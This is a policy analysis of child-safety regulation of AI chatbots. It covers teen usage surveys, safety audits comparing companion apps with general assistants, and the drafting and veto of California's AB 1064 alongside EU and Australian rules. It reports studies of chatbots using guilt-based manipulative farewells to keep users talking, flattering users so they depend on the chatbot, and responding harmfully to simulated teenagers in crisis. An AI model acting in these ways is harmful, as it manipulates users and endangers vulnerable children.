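Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often each kind of product harms children. Families sue over the worst cases, and a product with more users can produce more of these cases even if it is safer. Comparing the products requires knowing how children use them and how the products respond.

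### What teenagers say they use chatbots for

The most widely quoted figure, that 72% of American teenagers have used AI companions, comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Common Sense Media. The survey covered 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Of these, 719 came from a probability panel, which recruits people at random, and 341 from a non-probability panel, according to eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025).

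The survey defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explains that this could include Character.AI and Replika, but also ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions. But the question, as quoted by Nightingale, contrasted companions with "regular AI assistants that mainly answer questions or do tasks". A teenager who had joked with ChatGPT for five minutes might reasonably have answered either way. Robb told Education Week (2025) the figure was so high that some teenagers may have confused companions with the language models behind them.

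Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers in September and October 2025 about specific uses of chatbots, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). Far more teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork (54%) than for emotional support, and 57% had used them to search for information.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Share |
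|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Americans aged 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion, including an assistant used as one | 72% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Americans aged 13–17 | Use companions for social interaction and relationships | 33% |
| Pew, 2025 | Americans aged 13–17 | Have used chatbots for casual conversation | 16% |
| Pew, 2025 | Americans aged 13–17 | Have used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
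| Pew, 2025 | Americans aged 13–17 | Use Character.AI | 9% |
| Ofcom, 2026 | British chatbot users aged 8–17 | Have used one for company or someone to talk to | 9% |

The 72% and 9% figures do not contradict each other, because the surveys measured different things. Even so, supporters of a companion law could cite the first as evidence of an emergency and opponents could cite the second as evidence of a niche. Results differ even between emotional support and companionship. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 10% of American adults surveyed in February 2026 said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, but only 4% for companionship.

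Comparing use across products is most helpful for deciding which ones the law should cover. Pew's December 2025 report on the same teenagers found that 59% used ChatGPT, more than six times the share using Character.AI. Children also start using AI before 13. In a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, Common Sense Media (2026) found that 86% used AI and nearly a quarter used it every day.

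A 2026 review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The figure depends on what respondents took "encouraged" to mean, and nobody can check their answers against the conversations. The figure also covers conversational chatbots in general, so it does not show which kind was responsible.

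### What they type

Records of actual use avoid some of these problems. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 3,363 American children and teenagers typed into 88 chatbot apps between January and September 2025. Their parents had installed a monitoring app with a special keyboard. The researchers treated everything one child typed into one app on one day as a unit, and used a language model, checked against human coders, to label its themes.

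Children used the apps as tools, such as for homework or questions, in 62% of these daily records. Sexual role-play appeared in 15%, romantic role-play in 8%, friend-like conversation in 6%, and requests for support with sadness or anxiety in 3%. Sexual role-play was relatively more common among younger users. It appeared in 11% to 19% of the records of children under 12, though some ages may be wrong or an older relative may have been using the device.

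The kind of product mattered more for role-play than for confiding. Children used general-purpose apps mainly as tools, but they often engaged in sexual, romantic or violent role-play on apps marketed for companionship, such as Character.AI, PolyBuzz and CHAI. Of the 497 users who engaged in romantic role-play with any chatbot, only a little over 100 did so with ChatGPT. By contrast, more than 450 of the 852 who talked to a chatbot as a friend used ChatGPT, and more than 250 of the 417 who sought support for sadness or anxiety sought it from ChatGPT. A law limited to companion apps would therefore cover much of the sexual and romantic role-play but miss a large part of the confiding.

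The sample probably differs from the general population, because these parents paid to monitor their children. The study also left out chatbots inside social apps, such as Snapchat's My AI. It recorded only the children's words, so it can show that a child turned to ChatGPT when sad, but not whether the answer helped.

Companies have published larger studies of their own logs, but these mainly cover adults. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), by OpenAI and academic economists, used software to classify about 1.1 million conversations. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, games and role-play for 0.4%, and tutoring or teaching for about 10%. It excluded users who had said they were under 18. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million conversations and classed 2.9% as emotional or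 personal. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Anthropic requires Claude users to be adults.

These percentages look small partly because they count messages or conversations instead of people. A teenager who asks ChatGPT about homework 50 times and about loneliness once adds little to the share of messages about loneliness. In the keystroke study, friend-like conversation appeared in 6% of daily records, but 25% of the children had at least one such conversation.

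A small share of a large audience is also a lot of people. The six test products include a general assistant with 5 million minors and a companion app with 20,000. If 1% of the assistant's minors used it for company, that would be 50,000 children, two and a half times the companion app's total. The assistant would have more children using it for company at any share above 0.4%. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, mostly adults, that was about 1.2 million people a week.

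### Companion apps and assistants given the same prompts

Giving different products the same test can separate their behaviour from the size of their audiences. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, published in *JAMA Network Open*. A researcher posed as a teenager and presented each chatbot with three situations, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use, for a total of 75 conversations. Two paediatricians then rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced each one.

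General assistants responded appropriately in 83% of conversations, compared with 22% for companion chatbots. They recognised that the teenager needed further help in 90%, against 40%, and referred the teenager to a specific resource in 73%, against 11%. They also scored higher on empathy, at 93% against 42%, although companion apps are sold on their warmth. These results come from only three scenarios, tested in the first half of 2025. Brewster cautioned in Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* that the overall quality of the advice is hard to judge without a comparison with real clinicians.

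*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, makes the division less clear. It tested six products for Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI. One language model simulated six people in a suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Another checked the conversations for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as confirming a harmful belief or taking the place of professional care.

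| Product | Kind | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) | Companion app | 85% to 93% |
| Grok 4.3 | General assistant | 83% |
| Replika | Companion app | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General assistant | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | General assistant | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General assistant | 10% |

The three worst products were the two companion apps and Grok, which the researchers tested in its default mode as an ordinary assistant. A law covering only companion apps would have missed Grok, while one covering all six products would have treated Grok and Claude alike, even though their results on this measure differed eightfold.

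Grok also detected the crisis in 85% of conversations, so its bad results did not come mainly from missed crises. A legal duty to detect suicidal users would do little to prevent harmful responses from a chatbot that already detects them.

Liao and colleagues call the harm in companion apps "structural", but they say their data cannot determine whether it comes from training, instructions or product design. The sample included only two companion apps, so the harm could come from choices those companies made. One of the three Character.AI characters was a bully, which presumably raised the harm count, although the character presented as a therapist did slightly worse on the measure in the table. The grader was an OpenAI model, and one of the models it graded was also from OpenAI. Six outside experts reviewed the grading definitions but not the individual grades. The conversations used Singaporean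 settings and speech.

Audits measure how a product responds once a teenager is in crisis, but the risk also depends on how often such conversations happen. Suppose that 10% of the test companion app's 20,000 minors have one with it in a year, but only 0.5% of the general assistant's 5 million do. The app would have 2,000 of these conversations and the assistant 25,000. If the app behaves like Replika and the assistant like GPT-5.5, about 1,530 of the app's conversations and 4,180 of the assistant's would be harmful. The assistant is much safer per conversation but has more harmful conversations in total. The 10% and 0.5% are invented because nobody has published good figures for minors, and without such figures we cannot tell from the audits which kind of product does more harm overall.

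Audits also don't measure what happens to children afterwards. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affect their risk of suicide. Audits commonly count a referral to a crisis line as a success. But in one study of adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, none reported calling the line, and some found the referral distressing.

General assistants still fail too often for a law to safely ignore them. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbot models, using clinician-written scenarios about users aged 13 to 17. The models failed 43% of the safety criteria without special instructions, and 25% when they were told the user's age and instructed to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. With these instructions, failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%,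 but the models still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. Without the instructions, they also did worse on several medical criteria when the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal.

The study used the same models in both conditions and changed only the instructions. The company that builds a product usually writes its instructions, so two products running on the same model can differ greatly in how much dependence they encourage. This supports regulating the finished product instead of the model. It also means the maker of a general assistant can reduce this kind of harm without withdrawing the assistant from minors.

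### Evidence on single features

A law that defines the products it covers by their features, or that prohibits certain features, needs evidence that those features cause harm. Experiments have tested only some of these features, and most participants were adults.

Some of the clearest evidence concerns manipulative farewells. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes that users had typed into six companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot tried to keep the user with tactics such as guilt or a hint that it had more to show. The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments that randomly assigned 3,300 adults to a manipulative or a neutral farewell. The manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. One of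 the six apps, a wellness product, used no such tactics, so a companion app can work without them.

The experiments measured continued conversation, not damage to health. The manipulation could still justify a ban on manipulative farewells, and such a ban would place almost no burden on a tutoring chatbot. Companion apps may also help some users. In other experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking with an AI companion relieved adults' loneliness in the short term about as much as talking with another person (*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, 2025).

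There is also causal evidence that flattery does harm, and the problem affects general assistants as well as companions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A review, *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, reports the same effects on trust and willingness to return. A company that trains its product on users' ratings therefore has a reason to make it flatter them. Restricting flattery by statute would be difficult, however, because a tutor has to be able to praise a correct answer.

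The evidence that memory harms minors is much weaker. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that a stored profile of the user often made the models more likely to agree with that user. This suggests how memory could do harm, but the experiment tested only the models' responses, not their effects on people. Memory also lets an AI tutor return to a pupil's past mistakes. A definition based on memory alone would cover the school tutor, one of the six test products, with little evidence to justify including it.

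A chatbot's claims to be human are hard to separate from a generally humanlike manner. In the most relevant experiment, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15, two versions of a chatbot conversation. In one, the chatbot spoke like a committed friend, and in the other it made clear that it was not human. The children found the friendly version more humanlike, trustworthy and emotionally close, and those who preferred it tended to report more stress and anxiety and weaker relationships with family and friends. The experiment shows that the style affects how close a child feels to a chatbot after reading one conversation, but not that it caused the stress, since unhappy children may simply like it more.

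Longer exposure has produced less clear results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks, varying the voice and the type of conversation. People who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but loneliness may have led them to use it more. The assigned conditions had small, mixed effects. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones but tended to reduce emotional dependence. This evidence doesn't support a law that assumes personal conversation always creates dependence.

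### What children lose if the law covers tutors

A child-safety law that covers too many products is a problem only if the products it burdens are worth having. Randomised trials suggest that AI tutors can be worth having, but the results depend heavily on how the tutors work.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two versions of a GPT-4 tutor with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. One worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and raised practice scores by 48%. The other had teachers' guidance built into its instructions, gave hints instead of answers, and raised practice scores by 127%. When the students then sat an exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than students who had never had a chatbot. Students who had used the hint-giving version largely avoided this loss but showed no clear gain.

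Other trials found learning gains. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared a purpose-built tutor with well-taught classes for 194 Harvard physics students. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. They were undergraduates at a highly selective university, so a twelve-year-old struggling with fractions might not benefit as much.

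A 2025 trial by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a mathematics-learning company, tested a product closer to those a child-safety law would cover. The trial involved 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked each of the AI's draft messages and approved 76% with little or no editing. Pupils who received the AI's help solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils helped by human tutors alone. The difference is modest and the trial was small. Because tutors supervised the AI, the trial is also poor evidence about an AI tutor that a child uses alone at home.

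General assistants can provide similar benefits. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports on a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary-school students used Microsoft Copilot with guidance from teachers. Their scores on a test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to roughly the 62nd percentile. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching time.

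These trials measured learning, which is not usually the concern of a child-safety law. A tutor that lowers exam results does not necessarily endanger a child's mental health, and legislators who want to regulate it would need an education law. But the results matter for exemptions. In the Turkish trial, an ordinary chatbot used for schoolwork set students back, while in the Nigerian trial, a general assistant helped students when a teacher was in the room. An exemption for products labelled "educational" would not separate these two cases, and a ban on minors using general assistants would end both.

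## Sorting AI products by risk, 2024 to 2026

If a law defines the products it covers by risk, legislators don't have to decide whether a product is a companion or a tutor, but someone has to estimate the risk. The European Union did most of this in advance and listed the results in its AI Act. The original version of California's bill AB 1064 would have given the task to a new board, and Australia requires companies to rate their own services.

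### The EU's lists

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, describes the AI Act's four levels of risk. The AI Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk. Providers of high-risk systems must assess them before putting them on the market, keep logs and arrange human oversight, among other duties. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, so a chatbot must disclose that it is AI. Minimal-risk systems are left largely unregulated.

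Annex III of the EU AI Act lists the high-risk uses. Under education, it covers AI systems intended to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should receive, or detect cheating in tests. Evaluating learning outcomes includes using the results to steer a student's learning. Annex III has no entry for companion apps or for chatbots in general.

Among the six test products, the Act could, oddly, be stricter on the school tutor than on the companion app. The tutor keeps a record of each pupil's mistakes, and it could count as high-risk if it uses that record to choose the next exercise. Article 6 exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, unless they profile people, and a record of one pupil's weaknesses may be a profile. The companion app would normally only have to tell users that it is software. It could become high-risk if its maker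 added a feature that infers feelings from a user's voice or face, because Annex III also lists emotion recognition. Inferring the same feelings from typed words would not count, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data.

The list makes more sense for the harms its drafters had in mind. A faulty marking system can keep a child out of a school, which is a good reason to list pupil assessment. As a response to emotional dependence or self-harm, the list includes products it doesn't need to and omits some that it should cover. The European Commission can add uses only in areas already listed, so covering companion apps would probably take new legislation.

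The high-risk duties were set to begin in August 2026. An amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The Act also places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with further duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Because this threshold measures training computation, a companion app running on a small model stays below it regardless of how the app affects children.

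### The ban on exploiting children's age

The Act's bans, which have applied since February 2025, are a greater concern for companion apps. Article 5 forbids AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with the aim or effect of "materially distorting" the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A system must meet every condition to be banned, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

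The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret these conditions. One of their examples is an AI toy that encourages children to complete increasingly risky challenges, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. Under the guidelines, the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age protects everyone under 18. 5Rights Foundation's *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal* notes that the guidelines also identify chatbots that mimic human interaction as particularly harmful to children, who may become emotionally dependent on them. But a system is banned only if it distorts behaviour beyond "lawful persuasion", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A system probably stays within lawful persuasion if it is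 transparent, allows free and informed consent, and complies with other relevant laws.

This ban applies to both general assistants and companion apps, while a mathematics tutor would not need to change. Its weakness is the evidence it requires. A regulator could fairly easily make the case against a toy that dares a six-year-old to climb higher. The case would be harder to make against a companion app that a fifteen-year-old gradually comes to prefer to friends, because researchers know little about the long-term effects and the company could argue that the teenager chose to keep talking.

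### AB 1064's board and four levels

California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064, the *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*, on February 20, 2025, with Common Sense Media as its lead sponsor. The bill followed the EU's approach but applied it only to children's products. Its first version covered any AI system "intended to, or highly likely to, be used by children". A nine-member standards board would write criteria for sorting these products into four levels by weighing the likelihood and severity of foreseeable harm against the expected benefits.

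| Level | Harm compared with benefits | Examples in the February draft | Specific duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Harm probably outweighs benefits | Humanlike chatbots that offer companionship and are likely to cause attachment or harmful manipulation; emotion detection; social scoring | Take reasonable steps to keep children out |
| High | Benefits may outweigh harm | Pupil assessment or discipline; advertising targeted at children | Assess the product before and after release |
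| Moderate | Benefits convincingly outweigh harm | None | None |
| Low | Little or no foreseeable harm | None | None |

Developers would have rated their own products under the board's criteria and sent the ratings to the board. They would also have had to register products at every risk level, label them for consumers and submit them to independent audits.

Weighing benefits could have let the board put equally harmful products in different risk categories. A general assistant that harms 1 in 10,000 of its child users but helps most of the others with homework might have been moderate-risk, while a companion app with the same rate of harm and little benefit might have been prohibited. But the board would have had to decide how much improvement in schoolwork outweighs a case of self-harm, and its rules were not due until January 2027.

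The amended bill of April 10, reproduced in AGORA's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act April 2025* (2025), introduced the term "companion chatbot". It defined this as a system that gives humanlike responses, has features that can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, and is meant to meet users' social needs or will foreseeably be used that way. The February draft had prohibited chatbots "likely to" cause attachment or manipulate a child harmfully. The April version prohibited companion chatbots that "can foreseeably" cause a harmful attachment, manipulate a child into harmful behaviour or attempt therapy. Something can be foreseeable without being likely, so the amendment lowered the probability needed for a ban, but it also limited the attachment clause to harmful attachment.

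The April text also copied most of the EU's list of educational uses, including the evaluation of learning outcomes, into the high-risk level. The school tutor could therefore have needed the same assessments before and after release as a system that decides admissions. The board's deadline moved back a year, to January 2028.

Trade associations told the Assembly committee that existing evidence did not support the theory that chatbots harm teenagers' mental health, and compared that theory to earlier moral panics about new technology. The committee replied in its analysis that the bill prohibited only companion chatbots that were harmful by definition. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone would still have had to determine which chatbots were harmful.

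### The cuts of May and the rewriting of September

The four-level system was expensive. On May 23, after the bill reached the Assembly Appropriations Committee, amendments removed the board, the risk ratings, the audits, the labels and the public register. According to the sponsor's fact sheet, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids*, changes to the bill reduced its projected cost from several million dollars to the low hundreds of thousands.

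The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) limited "covered product" to what the April text had listed as prohibited, and divided these products into two groups. The first was companion chatbots that could foreseeably do one of the three harmful things, though manipulation counted only if it led to "legally cognizable harms". The second was AI used to collect children's biometric data, give them social scores, assess their emotional state or scrape images of their faces, with some exceptions. The bill banned making or using such products for children and required companies to take reasonable steps to keep children away from the rest. Evaluating pupils no longer made an AI product covered, so the school tutor would probably have been exempt.

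The cuts also removed a useful exception from the April text, which had allowed an otherwise prohibited use to move to the high-risk level if it was strictly necessary for a child's health or safety. The May text had no high-risk level but still covered AI that assesses a child's emotional state, unless it did so in a medical setting with a parent's consent or for emergency care. A general assistant that checked teenagers' messages for signs of suicidal intent might have become a covered product because of that safety feature.

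After minor changes in July, amendments of August 29 redefined "companion chatbot." The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) applied the term only to a chatbot that maintained a persona offering friendship, romance or sex, or claiming to provide therapy. To qualify, the chatbot also had to produce outputs likely to elicit emotional responses and actually sustain a relationship, whereas earlier versions required only the ability to sustain one. This definition, which came days after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, would probably have excluded a general assistant with no character of its own.

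This definition lasted one week. The amendments of September 5 dropped the wider class of covered products, along with limits on using children's data for training and protections for whistleblowers, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). Only companion chatbots remained, under a new feature definition. The final text, in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), covered a generative AI system that "simulates a sustained humanlike relationship" by doing all of three things:

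- remembering past interactions and preferences to personalise the conversation and keep the user engaged
- asking unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response
- sustaining a dialogue about matters personal to the user

The bill exempted customer-service systems, tools for a business's internal use, and systems "solely designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance. It did not exempt tutors by name.

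The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an analysis that includes the veto message, explains these choices. The bill's author adopted the three features from a New York law to make state rules more uniform, and removed several other provisions because opponents had objected to them. According to the analysis, the definition included general-purpose chatbots that simulate such relationships, such as the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used. A persona or a purpose would not have been enough because, according to the bill's findings, companion features regularly appear in products that their makers did not intend for companionship.

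| | February | April | May | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI meant for children or highly likely to have child users | The same, plus AI likely to process children's data or to be applied to them | Harmful companion chatbots and four other uses of AI | Companion chatbots only |
| What makes a chatbot a companion | It is humanlike and offers companionship | It is humanlike, serves social needs and can sustain a relationship | As in April | It has three listed features |
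| When companies must keep children out | Attachment or harmful manipulation is likely | Therapy, harmful attachment or harmful manipulation is foreseeable | As in April, but manipulation must lead to a harm the law recognises | Any of six behaviours is foreseeable |
| AI that assesses pupils | High-risk | High-risk, with a longer list of uses | Not covered as such | Not covered as such |
| Who rates the risk | The developer, under the board's criteria | The same | The company, then a court | The company, then a court |

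An operator could offer a companion chatbot to a child only if the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of any of six behaviours: encouraging a child towards self-harm, violence, drugs, alcohol or disordered eating; offering unsupervised therapy or discouraging professional or adult help; encouraging harm to others or illegal activity; having sexually explicit interactions; putting validation of the user's beliefs above factual accuracy or the child's safety; and optimising engagement at the expense of these safeguards.

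Until January 1, 2027, this rule would have applied only if the operator had actual knowledge that the user was a child. After that, operators would have had to treat a user as a child unless they had reasonably determined otherwise. Operators would have faced penalties of $25,000 per violation, and injured children could have sued. The Senate passed the bill 31–6, and the Assembly agreed to the final version 60–8.

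### The veto and the argument about a total ban

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025, and signed a narrower chatbot law, SB 243, the same day. In his veto message, Newsom supported the bill's aim but warned that its broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. He argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely and to check its output for bias and misinformation, which they cannot do if the law keeps them away from it. The bill contained no general ban, so his argument depends on how companies would have reacted. Those that could not meet the standard might have shut out everyone under 18.

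Trade associations had made a similar case. CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025), a letter on behalf of five industry groups, argues that the definition might cover nearly every chatbot. Most chatbots retain some context, and most will discuss personal matters if a user raises them. Because the bill did not define "emotion-based", it might also cover a chatbot that checked whether a user needed anything, or one that prompted a child to keep a journal about their feelings, which mental health professionals often recommend.

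Two of the features are common, as the letter says, but a chatbot had to have all three. The school tutor never asks about feelings, so it would have been outside the definition. Some of the letter's other points concern wording about products "intended to be used" by children, which the final text no longer contained. Its worst-case estimate is that the state could lose $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in tax revenue. This assumes that California would miss out on most of AI's economic benefits, which is an implausible result of a law about children's use of companion chatbots.

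The coalition's objections to the six prohibited behaviours were stronger. It pointed out that ordinary weight-loss advice could encourage an eating disorder that the chatbot would not know about unless the user mentioned it. It also asked how a chatbot should reply to a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real. It expected companies to stop offering minors customised tutors, translation tools and general assistants because of the high penalties and private lawsuits.

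Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill targeted the most harmful features of chatbots, such as erotica and addictive engagement, and would still have allowed educational tools (Axios, *California's next AI chatbots fight*). A spokesperson for Common Sense Media said the group needed to understand the governor's concerns better, because the bill placed "very strict limits". *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the group's founder blamed the technology lobby for the veto.

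The sponsors' reply works for the school tutor but not for a general assistant with memory. The assistant's maker could try to stay outside the definition by training it never to ask about feelings unprompted, but a language model might still do so occasionally, and the bill did not specify how often it could do so before meeting the definition. If the assistant met the definition, it had to be incapable of all six behaviours.

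In January 2026, the Assembly gave up the chance to reconsider the veto, according to CalMatters' *AB 1064*. Legislators returned to the subject that year with Adam's Law.

### Why "foreseeably capable" is so hard to satisfy

Nobody can review a language model's replies in advance, so its makers can make harmful ones rarer but cannot rule them out. Even a very small chance of a harmful reply in each conversation adds up over many conversations. If that chance is *p*, the chance of at least one harmful reply in *N* independent conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

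Suppose a model behaves in one of the prohibited ways in one conversation in a million, and each child has ten conversations a month. The test companion app, with 20,000 minors, would have 200,000 of these conversations a month and an 18% chance of at least one harmful one. The general assistant, with 5 million minors, would have 50 million, of which about 50 would be harmful on average. Those 50 are foreseeable, even though the assistant is as safe per conversation as the app.

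Testing can show that a model is capable of something, but can't prove that it isn't. To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than one in a million conversations, a company would need about 3 million test conversations without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble what children actually type. Current products fail far more often than this. In the crisis audit by Liao and colleagues, even the best of the six products behaved harmfully at least five times each in 10% of conversations.

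A court might have read "foreseeably" more leniently, to cover only what a careful company would expect in ordinary use. But the bill set no acceptable failure rate and gave no defence to a company that had taken reasonable precautions. A company would also have had difficulty calling a failure unforeseeable once its own tests, or a newspaper, had found a similar one.

The difficulty of complying also varies between the six behaviours. A company decides whether to optimise its product for engagement, so it can comply with that clause by changing the design. A filter can block most sexually explicit replies, though perhaps not all. Whether a reply encourages disordered eating depends partly on who reads it, and no setting can guarantee that a chatbot will never put validation above accuracy. The standard is therefore much more practical for a company's design choices than for every reply its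 model might generate.

This gave mistakes in the scope definition serious consequences. The February draft would have required weighing a product's benefits before banning it for children, but under the September text the only test was whether harm was foreseeable. A harmless product covered by the three features would have faced something close to a ban. Connecticut nevertheless adopted a similar standard in 2026.

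### Australia's tiers

Australia also starts from what a chatbot can produce, but accepts that some risk will remain. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registers those that give the community appropriate protection. According to eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025), the regulator objected to earlier drafts partly because their rules on companion chatbots did not cover chatbots inside social media and messaging services. eSafety registered the last six codes on 9 September 2025, and most of their duties began on 9 March 2026.

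Most standalone chatbots come under eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025). The code defines a "high impact generative AI" service as one that lets users produce material with machine learning and is "capable of" generating restricted material. A service is outside this definition if its controls make the risk of generating that material "immaterial". Companion chatbots are included if they meet the definition, according to a note in the code, but there is no separate test of companionship.

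The provider of a high-impact service then rates the risk that Australian children will use it to generate each type of restricted material: pornography, other highly explicit sexual material, self-harm material, high-impact violence and instructions for violence. High risk puts the service in Tier 1, moderate risk in Tier 2 and low risk in Tier 3. One chatbot can be in Tier 1 for sexual material and Tier 3 for violence. The provider must consider the service's purpose, functions and scale, its users' ages and the number of Australian children likely to use it, and must record its reasons. A service whose sole or main purpose is to generate a type of restricted material is automatically in Tier 1 for that type.

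The highest-risk services must use age assurance and keep children away from the features concerned. According to eSafety's overview, lower-risk services can either use age assurance or use systems that stop the chatbot from generating the material. A general assistant with good filters could therefore stay open to children without checking everyone's age.

The school tutor would probably fall outside the high-impact category because its filter blocks everything except mathematics. It would not need an exemption for education, and a tutor without a filter would not fall outside the category merely by being labelled educational. A company that had reduced failures to one conversation in a million could argue that the remaining risk was "immaterial", an argument AB 1064 did not allow. The drawback is that "immaterial", like "high" and "moderate", has no number attached, and the company makes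 the first judgement about itself.

The tiers also measure only the risk of restricted material. A companion chatbot that makes a child dependent on it without producing such material could receive the lowest rating for every type of material, although the regulator acknowledges concern in its overview about chatbots that simulate personal relationships.

eSafety had some experience of generative AI before the codes began. In September 2025, eSafety's *Formal Warning* (2025) found that an unnamed provider of high-impact generative AI services had broken an older industry standard. The next month the regulator ordered several companion providers to explain how they protected children. One was Character.AI, which reportedly had nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia, according to eSafety. By March 2026, some of the four companies that received these notices had improved their age assurance,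 eSafety reported. But most of the companion services questioned did not automatically refer users to support when they detected talk of self-harm or suicide (Biometric Update, *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*).

Two months after the codes took effect, eSafety (2026) ordered a "nudify" service, which makes fake nude images of people, to comply with them. Breaching such an order can bring a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. A service sold for making sexual images is easy to place in Tier 1. General assistants and companion apps are harder to rate because they can produce restricted material but mostly do other things.

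## The first legal definitions of a companion chatbot, 2025

New York and California each put a definition of a companion chatbot into law in 2025, and legislators have since copied both into other bills. The GUARD Act, a federal bill, proposed a third definition in October 2025, and China's internet regulator published a draft of a fourth in December. The definitions describe what a companion does, can do or was made to do, and none requires an estimate of risk. A product may meet one definition but not another.

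| Text | Date | What makes a chatbot a companion | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | In force November 5, 2025 | Design to simulate a relationship through three listed behaviours | Feature definition |
| California, SB 243 | Signed October 13, 2025 | Ability to meet a user's social needs | Capability test |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | October 28, 2025 | Design to encourage or facilitate simulated relationships | Purpose test |
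| GUARD Act, committee version | May 11, 2026 | Signs of affection, emotional disclosures by the user, or a persona | Feature definition |
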